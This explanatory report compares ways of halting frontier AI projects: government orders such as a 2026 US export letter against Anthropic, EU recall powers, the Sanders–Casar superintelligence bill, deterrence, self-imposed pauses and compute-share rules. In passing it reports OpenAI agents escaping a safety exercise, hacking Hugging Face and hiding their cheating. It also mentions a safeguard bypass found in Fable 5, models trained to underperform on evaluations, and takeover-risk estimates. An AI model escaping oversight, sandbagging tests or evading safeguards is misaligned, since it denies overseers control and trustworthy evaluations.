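# How a frontier AI project can be halted: legal prohibition, deterrence, a developer's own stop and internal self-improvement compared

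## What does it mean to halt a frontier AI project?

A frontier AI project is an organisation's effort to build AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each run one. Since 2023, researchers, politicians and some developers have argued over whether such projects should stop, for how long, and who should have the power to stop them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists four dangers behind the argument: people could lose control of very capable systems, malicious users could turn them into weapons, states could go to war over them, and whoever owns them could gain extreme power. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours an internationally coordinated halt.

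A halt is a temporary or permanent stop to a project or to one stage of it. A state can order one by law, a rival state can try to force one by threatening sabotage, and a developer can stop its own work. Less directly, a project might automate its own research, pull far ahead, and use its lead to stop the others or to pause its own work. How well any of these works depends on which parts of the project stop, because most parts can run without the rest.

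### What a project needs, and its stages

The most visible input is computing power, which means specialised chips and the electricity to run them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, the first large stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. OpenAI used more than 100,000 to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Because only a few dozen advanced factories make such chips, Barnett and colleagues treat computing power as the main place for a government to intervene.

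The other inputs are harder to see. A trained model consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, and if a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them. Staff and research ideas matter because better methods let a developer reach the same capability with less computing power, and because people can take what they know to another employer.

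With these inputs a developer works through five stages, which in practice overlap.

| Stage | What the developer does | What can go on if only this stage stops |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Tests ideas in experiments of various sizes and generates training data | Training runs that use known methods; use and sale of existing models |
| Pretraining | Trains a new model on a very large body of data | Research; further training of models that already exist |
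| Reinforcement learning (RL) training | Has the model practise tasks and rewards it for success | Research; pretraining of the next model; use of earlier versions |
| Internal deployment | Uses the model inside the company, for example to write code | Work by staff with older tools; training; sales |
| Release | Gives customers or the public access | Everything inside the company |

The last row describes something that has already happened. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that the company had finished training GPT-4 more than six months before releasing it, Business Insider reported. During those months OpenAI had the model but had not released it as a product. A rule that banned only release would recreate that situation. It would protect the public from some kinds of misuse but leave the developer free to use the model and train a better one.

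A rule against large training runs has a different gap. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), Denain and Wu of the research group Epoch AI estimated how much of three developers' research computing budgets went into the final runs that produced released models. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI, and 12.3% and 22.6% at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. An order that stopped only final runs would have left more than three quarters of each company's research computing budget untouched. Denain and Wu caution that they measured spending rather than arithmetic operations, and the OpenAI figure dates from 2024, so the exact shares may have changed. But they would have to be much higher before a ban on final runs amounted to a ban on research.

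Developers' own stops have also been partial. OpenAI paused RL training on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, but smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

Barnett and colleagues conclude that a government authority needs separate means of restricting training, the later training that refines a model, and inference, which is the running of a finished model. If a dangerous model already exists, limits on training come too late and the authority has to control who runs it. The essay *We're Not Ready* sketches a much broader halt, a global pause on raising general capabilities beyond the current state of the art, building more of the hardware most useful for large training runs, and researching methods that would contribute to the scale or capability of new models. Hardware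 is included because chips would keep improving while training was paused. If the pause didn't cover them, it might end in a sudden jump in capabilities as every developer started larger runs at once.

### The 2023 pause letter

The best-known request for a halt left most of these details open. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures. It called on all AI laboratories to pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, but not to stop AI development in general. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

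The letter named a stage but gave no way to tell which training runs the request covered. Nine days later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute restated the request as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4". It suggested that a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a run, could mark the line, but gave no number. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter also didn't explain how anyone would verify compliance.

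The letter also did not cover what the leading developer was doing. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, and in May he told the US Senate that it had no plans to do so within six months. Meanwhile the company was "doing other things on top of GPT-4", by which he probably meant plugins that connected the model to the internet and to other software, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). If his account was right, OpenAI could have complied in full without stopping anything. Altman had an obvious interest in finding fault with the letter, but he was right to complain that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause".

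In a debate later that year, people who worried about AI catastrophe could not agree on what "pause" meant, according to *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's account on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The organisers found nobody to defend the plain six-month version. Alexander thinks this is because the letter was a compromise, and people signed it in support of quite different positions, from a short delay before the most dangerous models to a total stop lasting decades.

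### Pause, slowdown, conditional halt and ban

The terms "halt", "pause", "slowdown" and "pacing" cover most of those positions. A pause is a halt that everyone expects to end. In a slowdown, the work continues at a lower rate. The two are easy to confuse because halting one stage can slow the whole project. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) presents the company's two-week RL pause as part of a temporary slowing of "the pace of scaling". Reporters also mix the terms. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) uses both "slow down development" and "pause in its development" for the same decision. By then the companies preferred the term "pacing", which does not imply a commitment to stop.

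A conditional halt begins or ends when a stated event occurs. Many companies' safety policies include something like this, and its value depends on how precisely the company has defined the condition. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one company promised in its policy to "pause development when necessary" without explaining what would make a pause necessary. A promise like that still leaves the company's managers to decide at the time whether to pause.

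The condition for restarting matters just as much. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in his own name, would rather have a test at each new level of capability than a single long pause after which the race resumes unchanged. Projects that failed would have to stop, but they would have a realistic way to qualify to restart. He doubts that anyone could sustain a stop for decades, and he thinks researchers need capable models to study if they are to make any progress on safety during a halt. Those who expect such research to fail, or to make models more capable by accident, would keep all projects stopped.

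Few people propose a permanent ban, meaning one with no end date and no condition for lifting it. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), most proposed international agreements are meant to end eventually, because broad limits would forgo the benefits of AI. Even the prohibition on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks) that the Future of Life Institute has sought since 2025 could be lifted if there were broad scientific agreement that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. A temporary ban might still become permanent. One participant in the 2023 debate pointed to moratoria on nuclear tests above ground and on some genetic engineering, which began as provisional and never ended.

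### The four pathways

Legal prohibition is a halt that one state orders or several agree on, with penalties for those who disobey. Countries already have legislatures, regulators and courts to impose a halt domestically, but no equivalent institutions exist between countries. Carlsmith therefore thinks domestic regulation is the easier task, though he is not very hopeful about that either. A domestic law can bind every company under its jurisdiction at once but not a project abroad, so proposals for a lasting prohibition usually become proposals for a treaty.

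Deterrence prevents a project by threatening its sponsor with harm greater than the expected gain. The main proposal in AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would threaten to sabotage each other's bids for AI dominance. If the threat works, the sponsor holds back and no sabotage takes place. If the sponsor goes ahead anyway, the rival has to carry out the sabotage or accept the project. The chief attraction of deterrence is that it needs little cooperation between the states concerned. However, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), another MIRI paper, calls the strategy reckless, citing the risk of escalation and questioning whether the standoff would be stable.

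A local stop is a halt that a developer imposes on its own project. A cautious company can do this without a law or a foreign government's consent. Carlsmith distinguishes two forms. A developer that is ahead can "burn" its lead, using the time for safety work without falling behind. A developer without a sufficient lead can drop out of the race, accept that others will overtake it, and perhaps continue to publish safety research. In both cases competitors can carry on, and the developer can reverse its decision whenever its managers or investors lose patience.

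Internal self-improvement is the use of a developer's own AI systems to speed up the research that produces their successors. The process becomes recursive when each model helps to build a more capable next one. By default this makes a project go faster, but a developer could also use the speed to bring about a halt. A project far enough ahead might use its systems to stop others, by persuasion, economic pressure or force, or it might use its lead to pause its own work. The people who control the project choose between these uses, provided that they still control its systems. The same speed can weaken the other ways of halting a project. A law written around large training runs may miss progress that comes from automated research, a saboteur has less time to find and hit a fast project, and a developer that pauses gives up more progress with every week.

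### Questions for each pathway

A fair comparison puts the same seven questions to all four.

- Who controls it? The party that starts a halt may differ from the party that can end it, and a chief executive, a regulator and a foreign intelligence service answer to very different people.
- What triggers it? Candidates include a fixed date, a test result, an accident, or a suspicion about a rival. Vague triggers invite argument at the worst moment.
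- Which stage does it stop? Stopping release leaves the model in the developer's hands, and stopping training leaves existing models in use.
- How fast does it act? A developer can stop a run within the hour: under OpenAI's rules of August 2026, staff should pause an activity that sets off the most serious alarms unless they can clear it within 30 minutes. Legislation and treaties take far longer.
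- How long does it last? A stop that ends before anyone has made the next model safer has only moved the danger to a later date.
- Can outsiders check it? A very large training run occupies data centres full of chips and draws a great deal of power. Small experiments and the private use of a finished model leave much less to observe, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes how little outsiders know about the systems that companies use internally.
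- What do rivals do meanwhile? If they continue, the halting project has only its lead to spend, meaning the time its closest rival would need to reach its present capability.

A developer may need to pause for longer than its lead over rivals allows. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical model of pacing, a useful pause has to begin before the risk passes an agreed ceiling, last long enough to make the resumed work safe, and end before rivals catch up. In one of its cases, even an immediate pause would need 35.5 months of safety research, but the lead allows only 12. In another model, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the follower starts six months behind but needs twelve months to catch a leader that has paused, which shows why a lead is hard to measure. The modellers assumed these lags rather than measuring them at real companies, and a developer deciding whether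 it could stop without losing its lead would have to guess its own.

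## What can governments already order a developer to stop?

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic had released both three days earlier. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was offered to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Anthropic began switching both off for everyone on the evening it received the letter. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first time a government had caused general access to a model to be suspended.

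### What the June order stopped

Anthropic now needed a licence to send the models to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person "wherever located", according to the letter as quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. US export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order also covered many people living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff.

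Anthropic suspended both models for all users, although American customers could in principle have kept their access. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer whose script was querying Fable 5 about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m. Commerce used a power it already had, and the halt took less than five hours.

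The order covered the transfer of two finished models to foreign persons and did not cover training. Anthropic's older models stayed on sale. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the loss of access in detail and does not mention any interruption to training. During the suspension, the company trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) to strengthen Fable 5's safeguards.

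The order did partly affect internal deployment, because Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access to the models. Alan Rozenshtein pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that such a control might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. He thought American developers would struggle to hire foreign talent if the control lasted. A long export order could therefore slow research at a company that employs many foreign researchers, even without forbidding any research.

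### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick cited two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this provision before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, published by Dawn, 2026). The second, in the Export Administration Regulations, lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia.

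Officials do this by sending an "is informed" letter, which binds the company immediately and requires no public consultation. Commerce sends such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, restricting every foreign person, whatever they wanted the model for, even though it rested on a rule about military intelligence in a few named countries.

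Lawyers also disagreed about whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Customers send prompts to a model running on Anthropic's servers and receive its answers, but the weights never leave those servers. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to apply this to someone who never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

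The government has two arguments. The first is that access might leak some of the underlying technology, because a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers (distillation). The Harvard Law Review essay replies that export rules do not treat releasing ordinary compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. The second argument, which Rozenshtein suggests, is that the answers themselves might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build, say, equipment for cyberattacks. That could justify controls on particular answers. He thinks a ban on all foreign access would also require the government to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not filter out the dangerous ones.

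Export law fits weights much better than it fits access, since whoever has the weights has the technology. But a control on weights would do little to stop a developer from working in its own country. A company that employed only US citizens and permanent residents and kept its weights in the United States could train a new model and use it internally without exporting anything.

No court has settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive but dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. Commerce can therefore use the same power again, and the next developer that receives a letter can still challenge it.

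### The dispute and the terms of the settlement

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around some of the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with cybersecurity tasks. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. He said the weakness was serious enough that the model could be used as a cyber weapon.

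Anthropic called the weakness narrow. It said on 12 June that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that other public models could do what Amazon's report described. It later tested that claim on eight models, including some of its own much weaker ones, and all of them reproduced the report's most worrying result. The tests suggest that the weakness gave attackers little they couldn't already get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and badly wanted its product back on sale, and the government has not published an assessment to compare them with.

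The way the government reached its decision did not help its case. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary celebrated the June order. These events don't prove that the order was a reprisal, but a procedure with published criteria would have made that suspicion easier to test.

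Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but said they should do so through a process set out in statute, with transparent rules and technical evidence. It also warned that if officials applied the same standard to every company, new releases would almost stop, because no developer can yet make a model that resists every attempt to get around its safeguards.

Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick wrote that he could change the list "at any time" and adjust the licence requirement if circumstances changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

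In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to Lutnick's letter, quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests. It also says it promised government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work with them, and computing power for their tests.

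The dispute was over two products, but the agreement also gives the government a say in how the company releases later ones, which may be its most important part. Other developers still cannot tell what would bring them a similar letter, or what they would have to do to get it withdrawn. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) criticizes the two sides for settling through private letters and leaving no published standard for issuing or withdrawing one. It also warns that companies may share less about their models' weaknesses if they expect that to lead to a recall.

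### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that took a much milder approach. It told federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government a frontier model up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on "trusted partners" for early access.

OpenAI complied with a request of this kind in June, postponing the full release of GPT-5.6 and first giving the model to a small group of partners the government had vetted. Sam Altman said he accepted extensive safety testing but disliked having "the government picking the customers". OpenAI also said such a process should not become the long-term default, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026).

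This may not have been entirely voluntary, since OpenAI had just watched Commerce shut down a competitor's best models. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's route. The framework itself carries no penalty, but a company that ignores it has reason to expect an export letter.

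The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, is also voluntary. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor might persuade a board to stop a dangerous project, but if the board refused, the accord would give the government no legal means to overrule it.

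### State laws on frontier AI

State legislatures have made binding rules, but mostly about disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries give officials some information about models that the public cannot use. The act does not let officials forbid a training run, a release or the internal use of a model.

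The act does allow California to enforce a company's own promises. A large developer must follow the framework it has published, and the state attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't. If a company has written that it will stop training when a model fails a particular test, but continues after a failure, the state can take it to court. A promise to pause "when necessary" would be much harder to enforce, because the attorney general would have to prove that a pause had become necessary. The company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. For a business that spends billions of dollars on computing, a $1 million penalty may cost less than a few days' delay.

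New York came closer to giving officials the power to block a model. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, focuses on requiring developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In either state, a developer can still legally release a model that officials think is too dangerous, if it has met its disclosure duties and followed its own framework.

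### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has gone further and written a power of recall into law. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models against the companies that supply them.

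The Commission would usually begin by asking for documents. If these don't show whether a company is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The company has to give them access, if necessary to the source code. Under Article 93 the Commission may then request that the company comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk the evaluation revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers models that customers already have. A recall would work well against a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but it could do little about weights the developer had already published.

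A company that refuses a measure requested under Article 93, or denies evaluators access, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. That is large enough to influence a decision about a release, though a developer that expected to earn much more from the model might still choose to pay.

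The European procedure gives a company more warning and more chance to answer than the American letter did. The Commission can open a structured dialogue before it requests anything, and if the company offers adequate commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The EU's courts can review its fines. These protections probably make the procedure slower, since an evaluation and a dialogue would take far longer than the five hours in which Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5.

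For general-purpose models, the act applies to companies that place them on the EU market, and Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before that point. The Commission therefore can't yet withdraw a model that is still in training. Once a company sells its most capable models in the EU, however, it must assess and reduce serious risks from developing them as well as from their use. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations of training compute. The Commission might therefore know about a large run while it is under way, but the act doesn't say that it can order the run to stop.

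It is less clear whether the act covers a finished model that its developer never sells. According to recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the act, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only runs safety experiments inside the company seems to fall outside the act. But if an internal model writes most of the code for the next commercial model, the Commission could argue that the internal model has become essential to a product, and the developer could answer that its customers never use it. The recital gives no test for settling this, and recitals only guide the interpretation of a law. Even if the Commission won, a developer based outside the EU could stop selling there and continue its research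 at home.

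## What would a national ban on superintelligence prohibit, and how would it be enforced?

Neither the US government nor the European Union has a clear power to stop a company from training a more capable model on its own premises. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want Congress to create one. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence, place a temporary pause on the most advanced systems below that level, and set up a federal department to enforce both.

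### The Sanders–Casar bill

The ban covers building superintelligence as well as deploying it, so keeping a system in-house would not exempt a developer. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the ban counts a system as superintelligence if it either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' statement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, gives overthrowing the federal government as an example of disempowerment.

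The performance test covers weaker systems than the term "superintelligence" usually does. A system slightly better than people at six of ten kinds of mental work might qualify. Whether it did would depend largely on whether "human" means an average adult or a leading specialist, and on how domains are counted.

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, narrowed this test during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their short summary, first proposed to cover any system that could "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. By 23 September, a system had to exceed people, and "a broad range" had become "most". The change makes the ban less likely to cover models already on sale. But the later statement also omits the easy-modification clause, which would have let officials act against a system just before it met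 the test.

The bill also covers systems approaching superintelligence. It lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Casar presented this as a ban on systems that display such characteristics, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters to companies because, if a capacity to deceive were enough for a ban, some existing models would probably fall under it. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

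The temporary pause uses a much simpler definition. It applies to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, the level at which developers must already notify the European Commission and a tenth of the level in California's law. The pause would start at once and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Neither condition requires anyone to show that the next models will be safe. A president could end the pause quickly by filling the posts and approving minimal rules, and Congress could prolong it for years by refusing to fund the department, without ever voting to extend the pause.

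After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit a plan before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. The department, advised by a board of experts, would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command.

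If a company built a superintelligence despite the ban, the department would supervise its destruction. Destroying an ordinary model would mean deleting every copy of its weights, so officials would have to know where all the copies were. The developer's staff would still know how to train another. Under the bill's second definition, the system would also be capable of overthrowing the government ordering its destruction.

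Individuals who violate or try to evade the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action that cancels a company's charter and permanently dissolves it. Companies could not budget for this penalty as they could for a fine.

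Penalties this severe need a clearly defined offence. A prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a system exceeded human performance in most domains, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. An engineer could argue that nobody knew, when the training run began, what the model would be able to do. The pause would be easier to enforce, because the prosecutor would only have to prove how many operations the company had used.

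### The bill's prospects

The bill did not yet have a number when its sponsors unveiled it. It is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree on much milder rules, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The day before the unveiling, President Trump told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". If he vetoed the bill, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

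The bill's sponsors said it should be a top priority for Democrats if the party retook the House and Senate in the November midterms, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse. Sanders and Casar would then have to reintroduce it, with Trump still in office for two more years.

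Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, endorsed the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal between the United States and China to end the AI race, did not endorse it. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

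### One training run under two definitions

The permanent ban depends on what a finished system can do, while the pause depends on how much computation goes into training. Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model for 60 days on 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 4 × 10¹⁹ a second across all the chips. The run passes 10²⁵ operations after about 69 hours and finishes at roughly 2 × 10²⁶. The company then improves the model with RL training and compares it with human specialists in 100 domains.

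| Moment | Limit of 10²⁵ operations | Ban on systems that beat people in most domains |
|---|---|---|
| The company plans the run | Officials multiply chips, speed and time, and forbid it | There is no system to test, and experts disagree about what it will be able to do |
| Day 3 | The run crosses the limit | The half-trained model is worse than people at most tasks |
| Day 60, end of pretraining | The company has been in breach for 57 days | The model leads in 40 domains and is legal |
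| After RL training | The company is still in breach | The model leads in 55 domains, so a prohibited system now exists |
| A rival later gets the same result with a thirtieth of the computation | The rival uses about 7 × 10²⁴ operations and stays within the limit | The rival's model is prohibited once someone tests it |

Under the outcome definition, the company commits the offence at some point during RL training, before anyone has measured the result. Officials who waited for proof would be too late to prevent the offence. They would also have to trust the tests, and a company could train its model to do badly on them.

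The input definition gives officials at least 60 days of warning, but it treats all computation alike. A weather model that used 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations would be subject to the pause even though it could only forecast the weather, while the rival in the last row could legally build the dangerous system. Legislators could lower the limit as methods improved, but each reduction would cover more harmless work and give officials more companies to watch. They would also have to decide how to count a small model trained on a large one's answers, since most of the computation behind it was done in someone else's run.

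A law can combine the two, as the Sanders–Casar bill does, by using inputs to decide whom to supervise and outcomes to decide what to forbid. Once the pause ends, stopping a dangerous system in time would depend on whether the department could predict from a company's plan what the model would be able to do, and developers themselves often get such predictions wrong.

### Freezing data centres

Six months earlier, on 25 March 2026, Sanders had introduced a ban based entirely on inputs. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) would forbid anyone to build or upgrade an AI data centre. The U.S. Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

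The bill covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale". It also covers any site above 20 megawatts that can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or that cools its hardware with liquid. An inspector could check these physical features without knowing anything about the models. But a liquid-cooled scientific supercomputer drawing 25 megawatts would count as an AI data centre even if it had never run an AI model.

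Existing data centres could keep operating. A developer that already had 100,000 chips could still do the training run in the table, and then build a more capable model if its researchers found better methods. The moratorium would therefore limit how fast frontier projects could grow, but it wouldn't halt any of them. Its effect would increase over time, because the ban on upgrades would presumably stop companies from replacing old chips with better ones.

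The secretary of energy could enforce the moratorium by issuing subpoenas, carrying out inspections and making future permits conditional on compliance. The bill sets no prison term or fine for building a data centre in violation of the moratorium. In case companies try to build abroad, it would ban exports of chips and computers for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws.

The moratorium ends only when Congress has expressly lifted it and has passed laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, protect against job losses, give the public a share in AI companies' wealth, and require local consent to new data centres and union jobs at them, among other things. Few countries, including American allies, are likely to have an equivalent set of laws. Congress might also decide that AI was safe but still leave the moratorium in force because it could not agree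 on labour policy. The conditions make sense as a programme for governing the AI economy, but they make the length of the halt depend on matters unrelated to whether a model is dangerous.

### Limiting how companies use their computing power

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, tentatively proposes regimes aimed more directly at the work inside a company. It suggests that the government start with the simplest.

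The government could temporarily pause improvements to frontier models, including internal ones, by requiring companies to use all their computing power on inference for outside customers. Companies could keep earning money from existing models but would have no computing power left for training. The group treats this as a stopgap because companies might prepare by generating training data in advance, and their staff could still find ways to run models more cheaply.

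A longer-lasting version would require a company to devote minimum shares of its computing power to certain uses, such as 70% to outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Because the shares would apply to all of a company's computing, they would also restrict experiments that a ban on large training runs allows. The company could not train on its customers' data or buy AI-generated data from others, since either would let computing reserved for outside customers contribute to research.

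Safety research and capability research are hard to tell apart, and a company always knows more about its work than a regulator does. The AI Futures Project therefore wants companies to publish nearly all the code and results from the share of resources set aside for safety. A company that used this share to improve its products would pay the full cost and give the benefit to its competitors. But companies might keep their best code out of published experiments, which would make the safety work less relevant to real models. The group would start the share at about 5% and raise it if the arrangement worked.

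Instead of setting minimum shares, the government could restrict which models a company uses in its own research, for instance to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. A new model would then reach the public before it helped to build its successor. The more AI systems sped up research, the more the rule would slow it. Auditors would have to judge which uses of a model counted as AI research, and companies would have an incentive to describe borderline work as something else.

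Under the regime that the AI Futures Project considers ideal, the government would directly limit the risk that a company's work would lead to an irreversible AI takeover, perhaps to 1% a month. Several outside assessors would estimate that risk for a coming period. A company could move faster when it had good evidence of safety, and would have to withdraw a model that behaved dangerously.

The 1% figure reflects the risk the group thinks a country acting alone might have to accept. In its example, going from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of takeover. Regulation might reduce that to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the combined risk would be about 42%. By comparison, the US aviation regulator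 allows at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The takeover estimates are illustrative guesses, so a limit based on them can't be much more reliable.

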